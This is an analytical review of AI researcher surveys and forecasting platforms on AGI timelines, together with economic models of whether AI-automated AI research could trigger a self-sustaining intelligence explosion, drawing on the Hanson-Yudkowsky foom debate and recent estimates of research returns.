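The figures in the last column are approximate, and most are interpolated between the dates that respondents gave. The December 2024 figure assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of the event in any year, if it hasn't yet happened, stays the same. This assumption fits the 2023 answers almost exactly. Respondents that year gave a median 24 years away, which under a constant hazard implies a 10% chance in under four years, as they also estimated. The two ranges at the bottom come from assuming either a rising or a constant hazard. The LEAP range also accounts for the panel's view that the event has only an 80% chance of happening before 2100.

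AI Impacts, like Müller and Bostrom, told survey respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. The resulting forecasts are therefore conditional on that assumption, and unconditional probabilities would be somewhat lower.

### How the dates moved

The median forecast in AI Impacts' surveys barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier within a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. In 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found no notable effect on respondents' opinions.

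Respondents' forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks that AI Impacts included in both its 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year in which each had a 50% chance of being feasible moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 tasks it moved later. Most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so a one-year shift matters more than it would for HLMI, but the change was still proportionally smaller than the change for HLMI. Respondents seem to have revised their general view of where AI was heading more than their forecasts of specific steps.

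Metaculus forecasts moved even further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, says the forecast time to AGI on the platform's questions fell from about fifty years to about five, as of 2025. In July 2026, the median forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. A single system must pass a long adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, and score highly on academic and programming questions. The median for a "weakly general" system, which must pass an easier set of tests without robotics, was August 2028.

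An AI could pass either set of tests and still be unable to do many jobs. LEAP's much more demanding definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This difference in definitions could explain much of the 18-year gap between the LEAP and Metaculus medians.

LEAP's question is also complicated because panellists forecast what most of the panel will agree on, and such forecasts are easy to misreport. After criticism from readers, the institute corrected one such result in its 2025 report and in *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. This is a predicted share of the panel, not a probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that progress will be slow could still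 expect a quarter of the panel to disagree. A forecast of whether a majority will agree, as in the AGI question, is closer to an ordinary probability, though a panel might take years to agree that an existing machine is AGI.

### Would machines improve themselves after reaching human level?

Müller and Bostrom asked people to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists and estimate the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty. The medians were 10% and 75%. In every AI Impacts survey from 2016 to 2023, the median probability of machines vastly better than humans was also 10% within two years of HLMI, and it was 50% to 60% within thirty.

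These questions don't specify whether AI would build the better machine or people would, as Legg expected. AI Impacts therefore also asked about the feedback loop directly. Its respondents read an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that within five years this could make progress more than ten times faster. Asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct, the median respondent answered "about even" (41–60%) in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

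Respondents also gave a median probability of 20% that the global rate of technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and 80% that it would do so within thirty. The 20% figure is compatible with an even chance that the explosion argument is correct, because the argument concerns a five-year period and someone who accepts that a feedback loop *could* speed progress tenfold may doubt that it will.

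Between 2016 and 2023, the researchers' median date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier. Their median estimates of what would follow it did not change, apart from the small rise for machines vastly better than humans within thirty years.

All these questions, like Good's argument, start from machines that already match or exceed people, so none covers a weaker system that improves itself up to that level. AI Impacts' closest questions were about some research tasks. In the 2023 aggregate forecast, AI had at least an even chance of being able to fine-tune an open-source language model on its own by 2028. The median forecast was 12 years for replicating a high-quality machine-learning paper and 19 years for researching and writing one.

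The median forecast for HLMI, meaning machines doing everything better than people, was 24 years away, only about five years after the median for AI writing good machine-learning papers. Respondents may have expected automated research to lead quickly to HLMI. Or they may have expected AI research to be among the last things automated, in which case self-improvement would contribute little to reaching HLMI. Their other answers give some support to the second reading. When AI Impacts asked them to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, "computer and mathematical" jobs were the most common category, with 91 answers.

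### Multiplying arrival by explosion

These answers can be combined only roughly. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI about a 25% chance of arriving within ten years and the explosion argument about an even chance of being correct. Multiplying the two gives a 12–13% chance of HLMI within ten years followed by a tenfold acceleration. Using the 20% chance of explosive progress within two years instead gives 5%.

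Strictly, though, medians from separate questions cannot be multiplied, because the product depends on which people gave which answers. Take three invented respondents:

| | HLMI within ten years | Explosion, given HLMI | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Ben | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Cara | 60% | 10% | 6% |

The medians of the first two columns are 25% and 50%, and their product is 12.5%. But the median of the three people's own products is 8%. If Ana and Cara swapped their answers about an explosion, the column medians would stay the same, but the three products would be 1%, 12.5% and 48%. The median of those products would be 12.5%, but their mean would be over 20%.

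AI Impacts asked about 1,700 people about HLMI and only about 300, chosen at random, about the explosion argument, so roughly 180 people should have answered both. Multiplying each person's two answers together would be sounder. To get its HLMI dates, AI Impacts fits a probability curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%, rather than taking the median of individual answers.

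Respondents also gave a single probability of an explosion, regardless of when HLMI arrives. An explosion may be more likely if HLMI arrives within ten years than if it arrives in 2100, since early arrival would suggest that AI research is easier than it looks. Even a correct product would give only the probability that AGI is followed by an explosion. Neither AI Impacts nor Müller and Bostrom asked how likely self-improvement was to be the route to AGI.

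### Asking about self-improvement directly

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five came from other companies and non-profits. The interviewers asked whether and how the researchers expected AI to automate AI research, how companies would use such systems, and what the risks were. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building more advanced AI, each time faster and better, until the process needs no people.

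Seventeen of the 25 participants described a similar sequence, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research projects. Twenty considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) summarised this as all but two saying that automated research could lead to an explosion.

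That summary is defensible, but the word "could" is an important qualification. In 16 of the 25 interviews, participants also raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned limited computing power as a possible constraint, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished running experiments from coming up with good research ideas, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part would be telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many of both. One participant, a researcher at a leading AI company, thought AI was already contributing to its own improvement and that the change would be gradual.

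Field and colleagues did not ask for probabilities, so their results can't be converted into odds. The sample was also far from random. Of 182 people invited, 25 agreed, and ten of those came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Another seven had written papers about self-improvement or closely related subjects. The interviews are better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of how many hold each view.

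In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when recursive self-improvement would arrive. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26% said it already existed, 21% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 3% said never. Fewer, 22%, thought AGI already existed.

Nearly half of this group therefore expected RSI by late 2028 or thought it was already here. But Cybernews defined it as a system that *contributes* to creating a better version of itself, which can then continue with little human help. Respondents could say it exists today or put it decades away, depending on whether they stressed "contributes" or "little human help". As in the Dartmouth poll of 2006, the figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. More than half of the respondents also thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

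### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023 AI Impacts asked some people when machines would be able to do all *tasks*, and others when machines could take over all *occupations*. The median was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, though the two dates should be close, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. In December 2024 the medians were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart.

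The question's wording changes the ten-year forecast by a factor of more than three. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance of automating all occupations by 2037, which implies about 7% within ten years, compared with 25% for automating all tasks.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. They suggest several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume no major disruption to science, so some may have allowed for disruption when they answered about occupations.
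- People who answered about all occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Thinking through particular jobs may have made the whole undertaking seem harder.
- "Occupation" may have brought physical work to mind more than "task" did.
- Some people may have thought about when employers would actually replace workers, although the question told them to consider only whether it would be possible.

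Answers also differ greatly depending on whether a survey asks for a year or a probability. Half of AI Impacts' respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023 the median was 17 years away for those who named years and 34 for those who gave probabilities. If the hazard rate is constant, those medians imply ten-year probabilities of 33% and 18%. AI Impacts weights the two versions equally because it doesn't know which is more accurate.

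There is some reason to estimate a ten-year probability from the answers of people who were asked for one, since this takes fewer steps and assumptions. But people may hesitate to give a high probability for a near date, and the published comparison can't distinguish that hesitation from real doubt.

Estimates of very low probabilities are particularly sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. Their answers differed by almost six orders of magnitude depending on the wording, and were much lower when the question gave examples of other unlikely events. AI researchers probably have a better feel for numbers, but if a survey produced a ten-year figure of 0.1%, we would still have little basis for judging whether respondents meant 0.1% or 3%.

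### Who answers

Between 69% and 90% of the people whom Müller, Bostrom and AI Impacts contacted didn't respond. If those who did had unusual views, the results wouldn't represent everyone contacted. For example, in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 65% of attendees of the conferences on general intelligence responded, compared with 29% of the most cited authors and 10% of the Greek association's members. The attendees supplied 72 of the 170 responses. Their median year for HLMI was 2040, the same as the overall median, while the other three groups' medians ranged from 2048 to 2050.

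The groups differed more on the question about superintelligence. The conference attendees gave it a 90% chance within thirty years of HLMI, and the most cited authors gave it 50%. The overall figure of 75% therefore depends partly on which groups Müller and Bostrom invited and who replied.

AI Impacts tries to limit this problem by writing to every author it can find, keeping the invitation vague and paying people to take part. Its *FAQ* reports that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, which means few quit because they disliked the subject. AI Impacts also checked whether people worried about AI were inflating the estimates of extinction risk. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This comparison is good evidence about the risk figures but only indirect evidence about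 the dates.

Two known gaps in the sample would both make the forecast dates too late. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were less likely to respond, and in 2023 those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, according to Portfolio, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

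The second gap could matter more, since company researchers and academics have quite different expectations. Most of the company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while the academics more often saw major obstacles. Some participants thought the company researchers had better evidence because they had seen one objection after another fail in their own laboratories. Others pointed out that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. An academic told the interviewers that colleagues might think you "a bit of a crackpot" for raising an intelligence explosion. Working at an AI company gives people both access to unpublished results and a reason to believe in rapid progress, so a survey that included more of them would be better informed but not necessarily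 less biased.

Superforecasters have no such stake in AI, and in 2022 their forecasts were much lower. Those in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The specialists expected it sooner. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened, which gives low odds for an unprecedented event. They also earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, so it provides little assurance about 2050.

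That difference has since narrowed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 exercise in which experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power combined with software efficiency) would triple by 2029. In the 2026 LEAP results, the superforecasters' median date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. Results so far don't favour either side of the argument over dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later did about equally well on questions about 2025.

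## Would AI research done by AI keep accelerating?

In AI Impacts' surveys, the median AI researcher thought there was about an even chance that AI doing AI research would make progress more than ten times faster within five years. The outcome depends on whether AI's ability to do research grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. Economists have expressed this as a testable condition, but the data are still poor.

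### One system or a whole industry?

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued online about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought a single system could do this, and Hanson thought it very unlikely. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools all help to improve one another. The company keeps its improvements secret until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Tools have always helped people make better tools, yet he counted no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

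Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying UberTool's plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It then lost most of its funding and dispersed, without becoming radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought the team fell short because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

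Yudkowsky answered that the key factor was how quickly a competitor's output became an input to its next round of work. He thought this speed, and the way early wins make later wins easier, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. He accepted that investors exaggerate, but he saw no reason to expect an innovation that really was larger than farming to have a smaller effect.

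Engelbart's work is a weak precedent for automated research because tools like his mouse help engineers but don't do the engineering themselves. Hanson's point about small insights has held up better, since Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in the efficiency of AI software to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs. In *Foom Update*, Hanson added that the best AI systems were not much better than the second and third best, which is weak evidence against one system getting far ahead of the others.

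But small insights are an obstacle only if AI can't find them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noah Smith in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), argues that AI research is largely a persistent search for easy improvements, and that AI already excels at this kind of search in mathematics.

Self-improving AI also doesn't need one system to overtake the world. Hanson expected leaks of information between competitors to keep any one of them from pulling far ahead, but the same leaks can strengthen the feedback loop across the industry. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows this with a model of several companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each gain at one leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same company and 0.4 times as large at the other. Without leaks, each company's gains would shrink at every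 step and die away. With them, each gain leads to further gains totaling 1.1 times its size, so gains across the two companies keep growing.

### The condition for acceleration

Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling $A$ halves the computing needed for the same result. Let $R$ be the amount of research done each year. Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard model in the economics of growth, in which software efficiency grows at the rate

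$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = R^{a} A^{-b},$$

with units chosen so that the equation needs no other constant.

The exponent $a$ measures how strongly the growth rate responds to extra research. If $a$ is 1, doubling the research doubles the growth rate. If $a$ is 0.5, doubling the research raises the growth rate only 1.4-fold, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent $b$ measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If $b$ is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same amount of research produces.

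When a fixed number of people do the research, progress slows. When AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, $R$ rises with $A$, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers or better ones. If $R$ rises in proportion to $A$, the growth rate becomes $A^{a-b}$, which increases over time only if $a$ is larger than $b$, that is, if $r = a/b$ exceeds 1. The return to research, $r$, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once.

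Take $b = 1$ and suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If $a = 1.2$, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and the lengths form a series that converges:

$$1 + 0.87 + 0.87^2 + \dots \approx 7.7 \text{ years}.$$

Efficiency would then become infinite in less than eight years. If $a = 0.7$, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, so efficiency never becomes infinite. It does keep rising, and after ten years it is about 54 times its starting level.

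The model breaks down at 7.7 years, so that figure shouldn't be read as a forecast. The twentieth doubling would have to take 26 days, which may be too short to train a large model even once. Ord shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time for each cycle of the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Burtsev derives a related limit from the ratio of the feedback's strength to the rate at which research gets harder. If that ratio is 1.2 and each new generation of AI takes six months to build, a small gain takes at least 1.9 years to double. Adding researchers or chips can't beat that limit unless it shortens the time between generations.

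The value of $r$ also doesn't determine how quickly progress accelerates. With $a = 0.12$ and $b = 0.1$, $r$ is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only 1.4% less time than the last, and the whole series of doublings takes about 73 years. Progress would look almost steady over the ten years in which the earlier example has an explosion.

Returns could also diminish faster than any fixed exponent allows. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) raised this objection to Good's argument on its blog, comparing machine design to chess, where extra computing improves play less and less. If intelligence improved at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it would grow like $T \log T$ after a time $T$, barely faster than a straight line. CITP considered such diminishing returns very plausible in machine design but did not claim to have measured them.

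### What is the return to research?

Past progress gives an estimate of $r$ if software efficiency grew at a constant rate, which means that research effort grew just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. In that case, $r$ is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, both measured on a logarithmic scale.

Cunningham and colleagues do this calculation assuming that research input triples each year, because estimates of staff growth at leading AI companies range from twofold to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. They use an estimate that software efficiency also triples each year, so $r$ is about 1, on the border.

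They list several other estimates of software progress, and Genewein and colleagues cite one of sixfold a year. The choice among them moves $r$ well to either side of the border. (Pretraining is the initial, most general stage of training.)

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | $r$, if research input triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Pretraining, small models | 0.4 |
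| 2.5× | Pretraining, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3× | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5× | The whole development process | 1.1 |
| 6× | Recent models, across many benchmarks | 1.6 |
| 10× | The whole development process | 2.1 |

The growth of research input is just as uncertain. If input only doubled each year instead of tripling, every $r$ in the table would be 1.6 times as high. If AI agents were already contributing a lot, input would have more than tripled each year and $r$ would be lower. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the agents' contribution because they think the share is still small and because their estimate of software progress dates from 2024.

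Two earlier studies, by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and by Eth and Davidson (2025), looked at the history of software progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both found that better software alone does not make progress accelerate when research effort is fixed. This means that $b$ is positive, so improvements do get harder to find. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of self-improvement and also concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Neither finding alone shows that $r$ is below 1, which would require improvements to get harder to find faster than a growing AI workforce can compensate.

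*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought study by Eth and Davidson, considers AI that can run the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing new systems. According to Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), doubling the number of researchers in Eth and Davidson's illustrative model doubles the number of papers, while Chan and colleagues assume that doubling effective research labour speeds up software progress about 2.6-fold. In the equation above, that corresponds to an $a$ of about 1.4, which is generous because larger teams usually duplicate some work.

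On these estimates, runaway software progress is quite possible but far from established. Because $r$ could be 0.4 or 2.1, there is reason for a ten-year forecast to give substantial weight to both acceleration and slowdown.

### Do experiments need more computers?

So far $R$ has risen in proportion to $A$, which assumes that research needs only researchers. But AI research also requires experiments, and a company with a million automated researchers would still have a limited number of chips to run them on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

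Suppose research labour contributes a share $s$ of research input and experimental computing contributes the rest:

$$R = L^{s} E^{1-s}.$$

If the labour $L$ grows with $A$ but the computing $E$ stays fixed, $R$ grows only as $A^{s}$. Acceleration then requires $r$ to exceed $1/s$ instead of 1.

There are two rough ways to estimate $s$. If companies spend their money sensibly, labour's share of the cost should approximate its share of the contribution to research. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training models, and with $s$ at a third, $r$ would have to exceed 3. The other way is to use a survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to separate questions were 30% of the team's computing and 40% of its staff. If those two losses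 would set research back equally, labour's share is about 41%, and $r$ would have to exceed 2.4. The highest estimate of $r$ in the table, 2.1, is below both thresholds.

These shares may not stay fixed. If plentiful labour can stand in for computing, for example by choosing experiments more carefully, labour's share will grow as AI researchers multiply. If labour and computing have to increase together, labour's share will shrink towards zero and the loop will stall. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this by examining how AI companies' use of researchers and computing changed with their relative prices. They found that researchers could readily replace computing when it was measured by its raw amount, but that companies needed both together when it was measured by the number of experiments it could support at the scale of the best current models. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

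One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles and the same chips can run twice as many useful experiments, experimental capacity rises with $A$ and the condition goes back to $r > 1$. The result that counts experiments at the frontier's scale may also depend on the period it covers, when training runs were growing four- or fivefold a year and each frontier-sized experiment therefore needed more and more computing. That growth would stop if total computing were fixed.

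The reply is weaker if the best improvements work only on larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that software progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. In an extreme version of their model, better algorithms help only while computing power for training keeps growing, so capability levels off when the supply of chips does. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation, which is that researchers may have found algorithms suited to huge models because they expected to have huge models. If computing power were fixed, researchers would have a reason to look for other kinds.

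The supply of computing power also won't stay fixed for ten years. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for chips, which help produce more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening at individual companies. This loop is slower than one involving only software because people have to build the chips and data centres, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But a slow loop matters more over ten years than over one, so a computing bottleneck is good evidence against an explosion within months but much weaker evidence against AGI within a decade.

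### How strong is the loop today?

AI has not yet taken over AI research, so the present loop is weaker than the fully automated one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines results from many benchmarks. The calculation has three steps:

1. *From research to software.* They take $r$ to be 1, so doubling research input doubles software efficiency.
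2. *From software to capability.* They assume that doubling software efficiency helps as much as doubling the computing used in training, which adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score.
3. *From capability to research.* To sustain itself, the loop needs those 4.5 points to double research input again. That works out at about 15% more research for every point.

To see whether AI has reached this threshold, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies in early 2025 had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that it made them four times as productive. If productivity rose fourfold over 16 points, it doubled every eight points, or grew 9% per point. On these figures, the loop is a little over half as strong as it must be to reach the threshold.

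Anthropic's own staff reported the fourfold figure, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely an overestimate. It also covers only the work people do, which is just part of research. Both problems suggest that the real feedback loop is weaker than the figure implies.

But the 9% probably understates the benefit of the latest points, because it is an average and AI's usefulness to researchers has probably been rising with each point. If the benefit per point rose steadily from zero, the latest points would be worth twice the average, giving a doubling every four points, which would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If the total gain were twofold instead of fourfold, the same calculation would give a doubling every eight points, which isn't enough.

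The assumption that $r$ is 1 also matters a great deal. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, $r$ is 2.1, and even the average would meet the lower requirement of a doubling about every nine points. There is some reason to doubt the tenfold estimate, because software progress that fast should add about 15 ECI points a year, and growth in training compute should add another nine or ten. Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16 points in total, which fits threefold software progress much better.

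To tell whether AI research done by AI would keep accelerating, researchers have to measure how much each gain in capability adds to later research. Observing faster progress isn't enough, because Burtsev shows that progress can be rapid even when gains don't speed up later research, and that a self-sustaining acceleration can be too slow at first to notice. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Dean Ball notes in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) that critics attribute the gains to even faster growth in spending on computing.

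Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, because the feedback loop appears to be strengthening. Their result should lower the odds that such acceleration has already begun, but it is weak evidence about whether it will begin within ten years. AI would only have to become about twice as useful per point of capability, and that ratio has changed by more than a factor of two over the last two years.

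### Does the loop need to be five to ten times stronger?

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical in a September 2026 guest post on Smith's blog, calculating that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to do research autonomously eventually, but doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

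His case rests on three observations:

- *Real research is harder than the benchmarks suggest.* OpenAI's models completed only 86% of its internal research tasks without help even when the task would take a person less than 15 minutes. By extrapolating from benchmarks, Naam would have expected about 80% success on tasks lasting four hours. The actual length at 80% success was around 15 minutes.
- *More AI activity produces much less additional research.* OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per researcher, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher.
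- *Keeping up the pace takes ever more resources.* Both training and the time that models spend reasoning bring steeply diminishing returns.

If AI has made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since February 2025, Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a gap of the size Naam found. Gains that small are plausible. A METR survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would leave the loop about four to seven times too weak. A single disputed number, the amount by which AI has raised researchers' productivity, can therefore account for most of the difference between "about half the necessary strength" and "a tenth to a fifth".

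Naam's evidence for a low number is open to challenge. If 124 times as many tokens produce 1.6 times as many experiments, each doubling of tokens yields only about 7% more. But chips limit how many experiments a company can run, and AI might help more by improving experiments than by adding to them. The 124-fold increase also started from very light use. Finally, token counts measure how much AI the researchers used, but the strength of the loop depends on how much they gain when the AI becomes more capable.

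He also found no clear improvement on OpenAI's research tasks over the first seven months of 2026 when he measured the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. But in OpenAI's later figures, its agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Both findings could be right, because a system can get much better at long tasks and still fail one short task in seven. Reliability matters for full automation, which requires completing many tasks in sequence. Still, the October figures make it hard to argue that AI's ability to do research has not improved.

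In his follow-up post, Naam considers the effect of adding more AI researchers. He argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but does little to help them solve harder ones. In the clearest experiments, he says, the benefit grows logarithmically or more slowly with the number of agents. If output grew as the number of agents raised to the power 0.1, doubling output would take 1,024 times as many agents.

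A low exponent $a$ does not by itself put $r$ below 1, because $r$ also depends on $b$. Human researchers get in each other's way too, and the historical estimates of $r$ already include that, so Naam's evidence lowers $r$ only if extra AI agents add less than extra people did. But it does make a sudden explosion less likely, because a small $a$ slows the acceleration even when $r$ is above 1, as in the 73-year example. Truly logarithmic returns would weaken the feedback loop even more, because they eventually fall below the returns from any fixed positive exponent.

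The experiments may also soon be out of date. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* (2026), OpenAI has begun training models alongside other agents, where they are given tools to message each other and encouraged to achieve goals together. Earlier attempts to get agents to cooperate had not worked very well. In September, OpenAI said that about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. This doesn't show how much a group a tenth the size would have done, so it doesn't answer Naam's point about returns.

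Naam's calculation is a good argument against forecasts of a runaway in 2026 or 2027, but a much weaker argument for low odds over ten years. A loop that needs to become five to ten times stronger is far from a runaway if its strength stays constant. However, Naam himself wrote that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

### Ceilings, spurts and missing data

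Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions in any finite system to slow growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. The frictions they discuss include diminishing returns that require exponentially more computing for steady gains in capability, more advanced systems that cost much more to run, and a shortage of high-quality data. Nobody knows when these frictions would take effect in AI research.

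Cunningham and colleagues show how a spurt can end when AI improves only part of the process. Suppose building a model involves two kinds of computation that cost the same, and AI can improve the efficiency of only one. Even if AI makes that one almost free, the total cost only halves. Other parts can improve only up to a limit. For example, chip-level code that already runs at 50% of the maximum possible speed can become at most twice as fast.

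Burtsev gets a similar result by assuming a limit on what one research paradigm can achieve. As AI approaches the limit, further improvements become harder, and the feedback loop eventually falls below the threshold for self-amplification. His example uses an invented scale, with the present at 0, AGI at 0.5 and the paradigm's limit at 1. By his formula, the feedback must start at twice the threshold to stay above it all the way to AGI. If it started weaker, progress would be slowing over the last part of the distance. A runaway could therefore begin and then fade before AI reached general intelligence, though a new paradigm could restart it.

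A lack of data could make it especially hard for AI to become general. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can produce its own training material where answers are easy to check. For example, it can write many mathematics problems and keep only those whose solutions prove correct. This also works well for coding, but AI will probably need new methods before it can learn other work from as little data as people do.

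Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic and think systems could overcome the shortage by learning from their own interactions with simulations and the real world. If they are wrong, self-improvement might produce AI that excels at raising benchmark scores but cannot do most other intellectual work. Cunningham and colleagues consider such narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Narrow acceleration matters more to a forecast of *general* AI through self-improvement than a slightly lower $r$ does, because further doublings in efficiency might not bring AGI any closer.

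### How much does a ten-year forecast depend on r?

A return below 1 rules out runaway growth in software when the supply of computing is fixed. It doesn't rule out AGI, because software may reach it even if each doubling takes longer than the last. The table shows how long various numbers of doublings of software efficiency would take after AI takes over the research, assuming that $b$ is 1, the first doubling takes a year and computing stays fixed.

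| Doublings needed | Fixed human research | AI research, $r$ = 0.7 | AI research, $r$ = 1 | AI research, $r$ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 years | 3.7 years | 3 years | 2.6 years |
| 5 | 31 years | 7.9 years | 5 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 | 1,023 years | 30 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| 20 | Over a million years | 273 years | 20 years | 7.2 years |

If AGI is three doublings away when AI takes over the research, it arrives within four years whether $r$ is 0.7 or 1.2. If it is ten doublings away, it takes six years if $r$ is 1.2 and thirty if $r$ is 0.7. Software efficiency has recently been tripling each year, or doubling every seven and a half months. If automated research began at that pace, all these times would be more than a third shorter.

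The left-hand column unrealistically holds computing and the number of human researchers constant, when both have been growing. Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly growth from better chips (1.5-fold), larger investment (2.5-fold) and better software (threefold), and round the result down to tenfold a year. That is more than three doublings a year without any self-improvement. Limits on money and electricity mean the trend can't last indefinitely, but it could cover much of the distance to AGI before a weak self-improvement loop stalled.

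Models that combine automation with growing hardware and spending produce short transitions. *the ai explosion might never happen*, by Newman, summarises Davidson's earlier model of AI takeoff, which estimates the time between AI being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to automate all of them. The median is 2.9 years, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Most of that range is under ten years, though Newman is more conservative about how much self-improvement would contribute.

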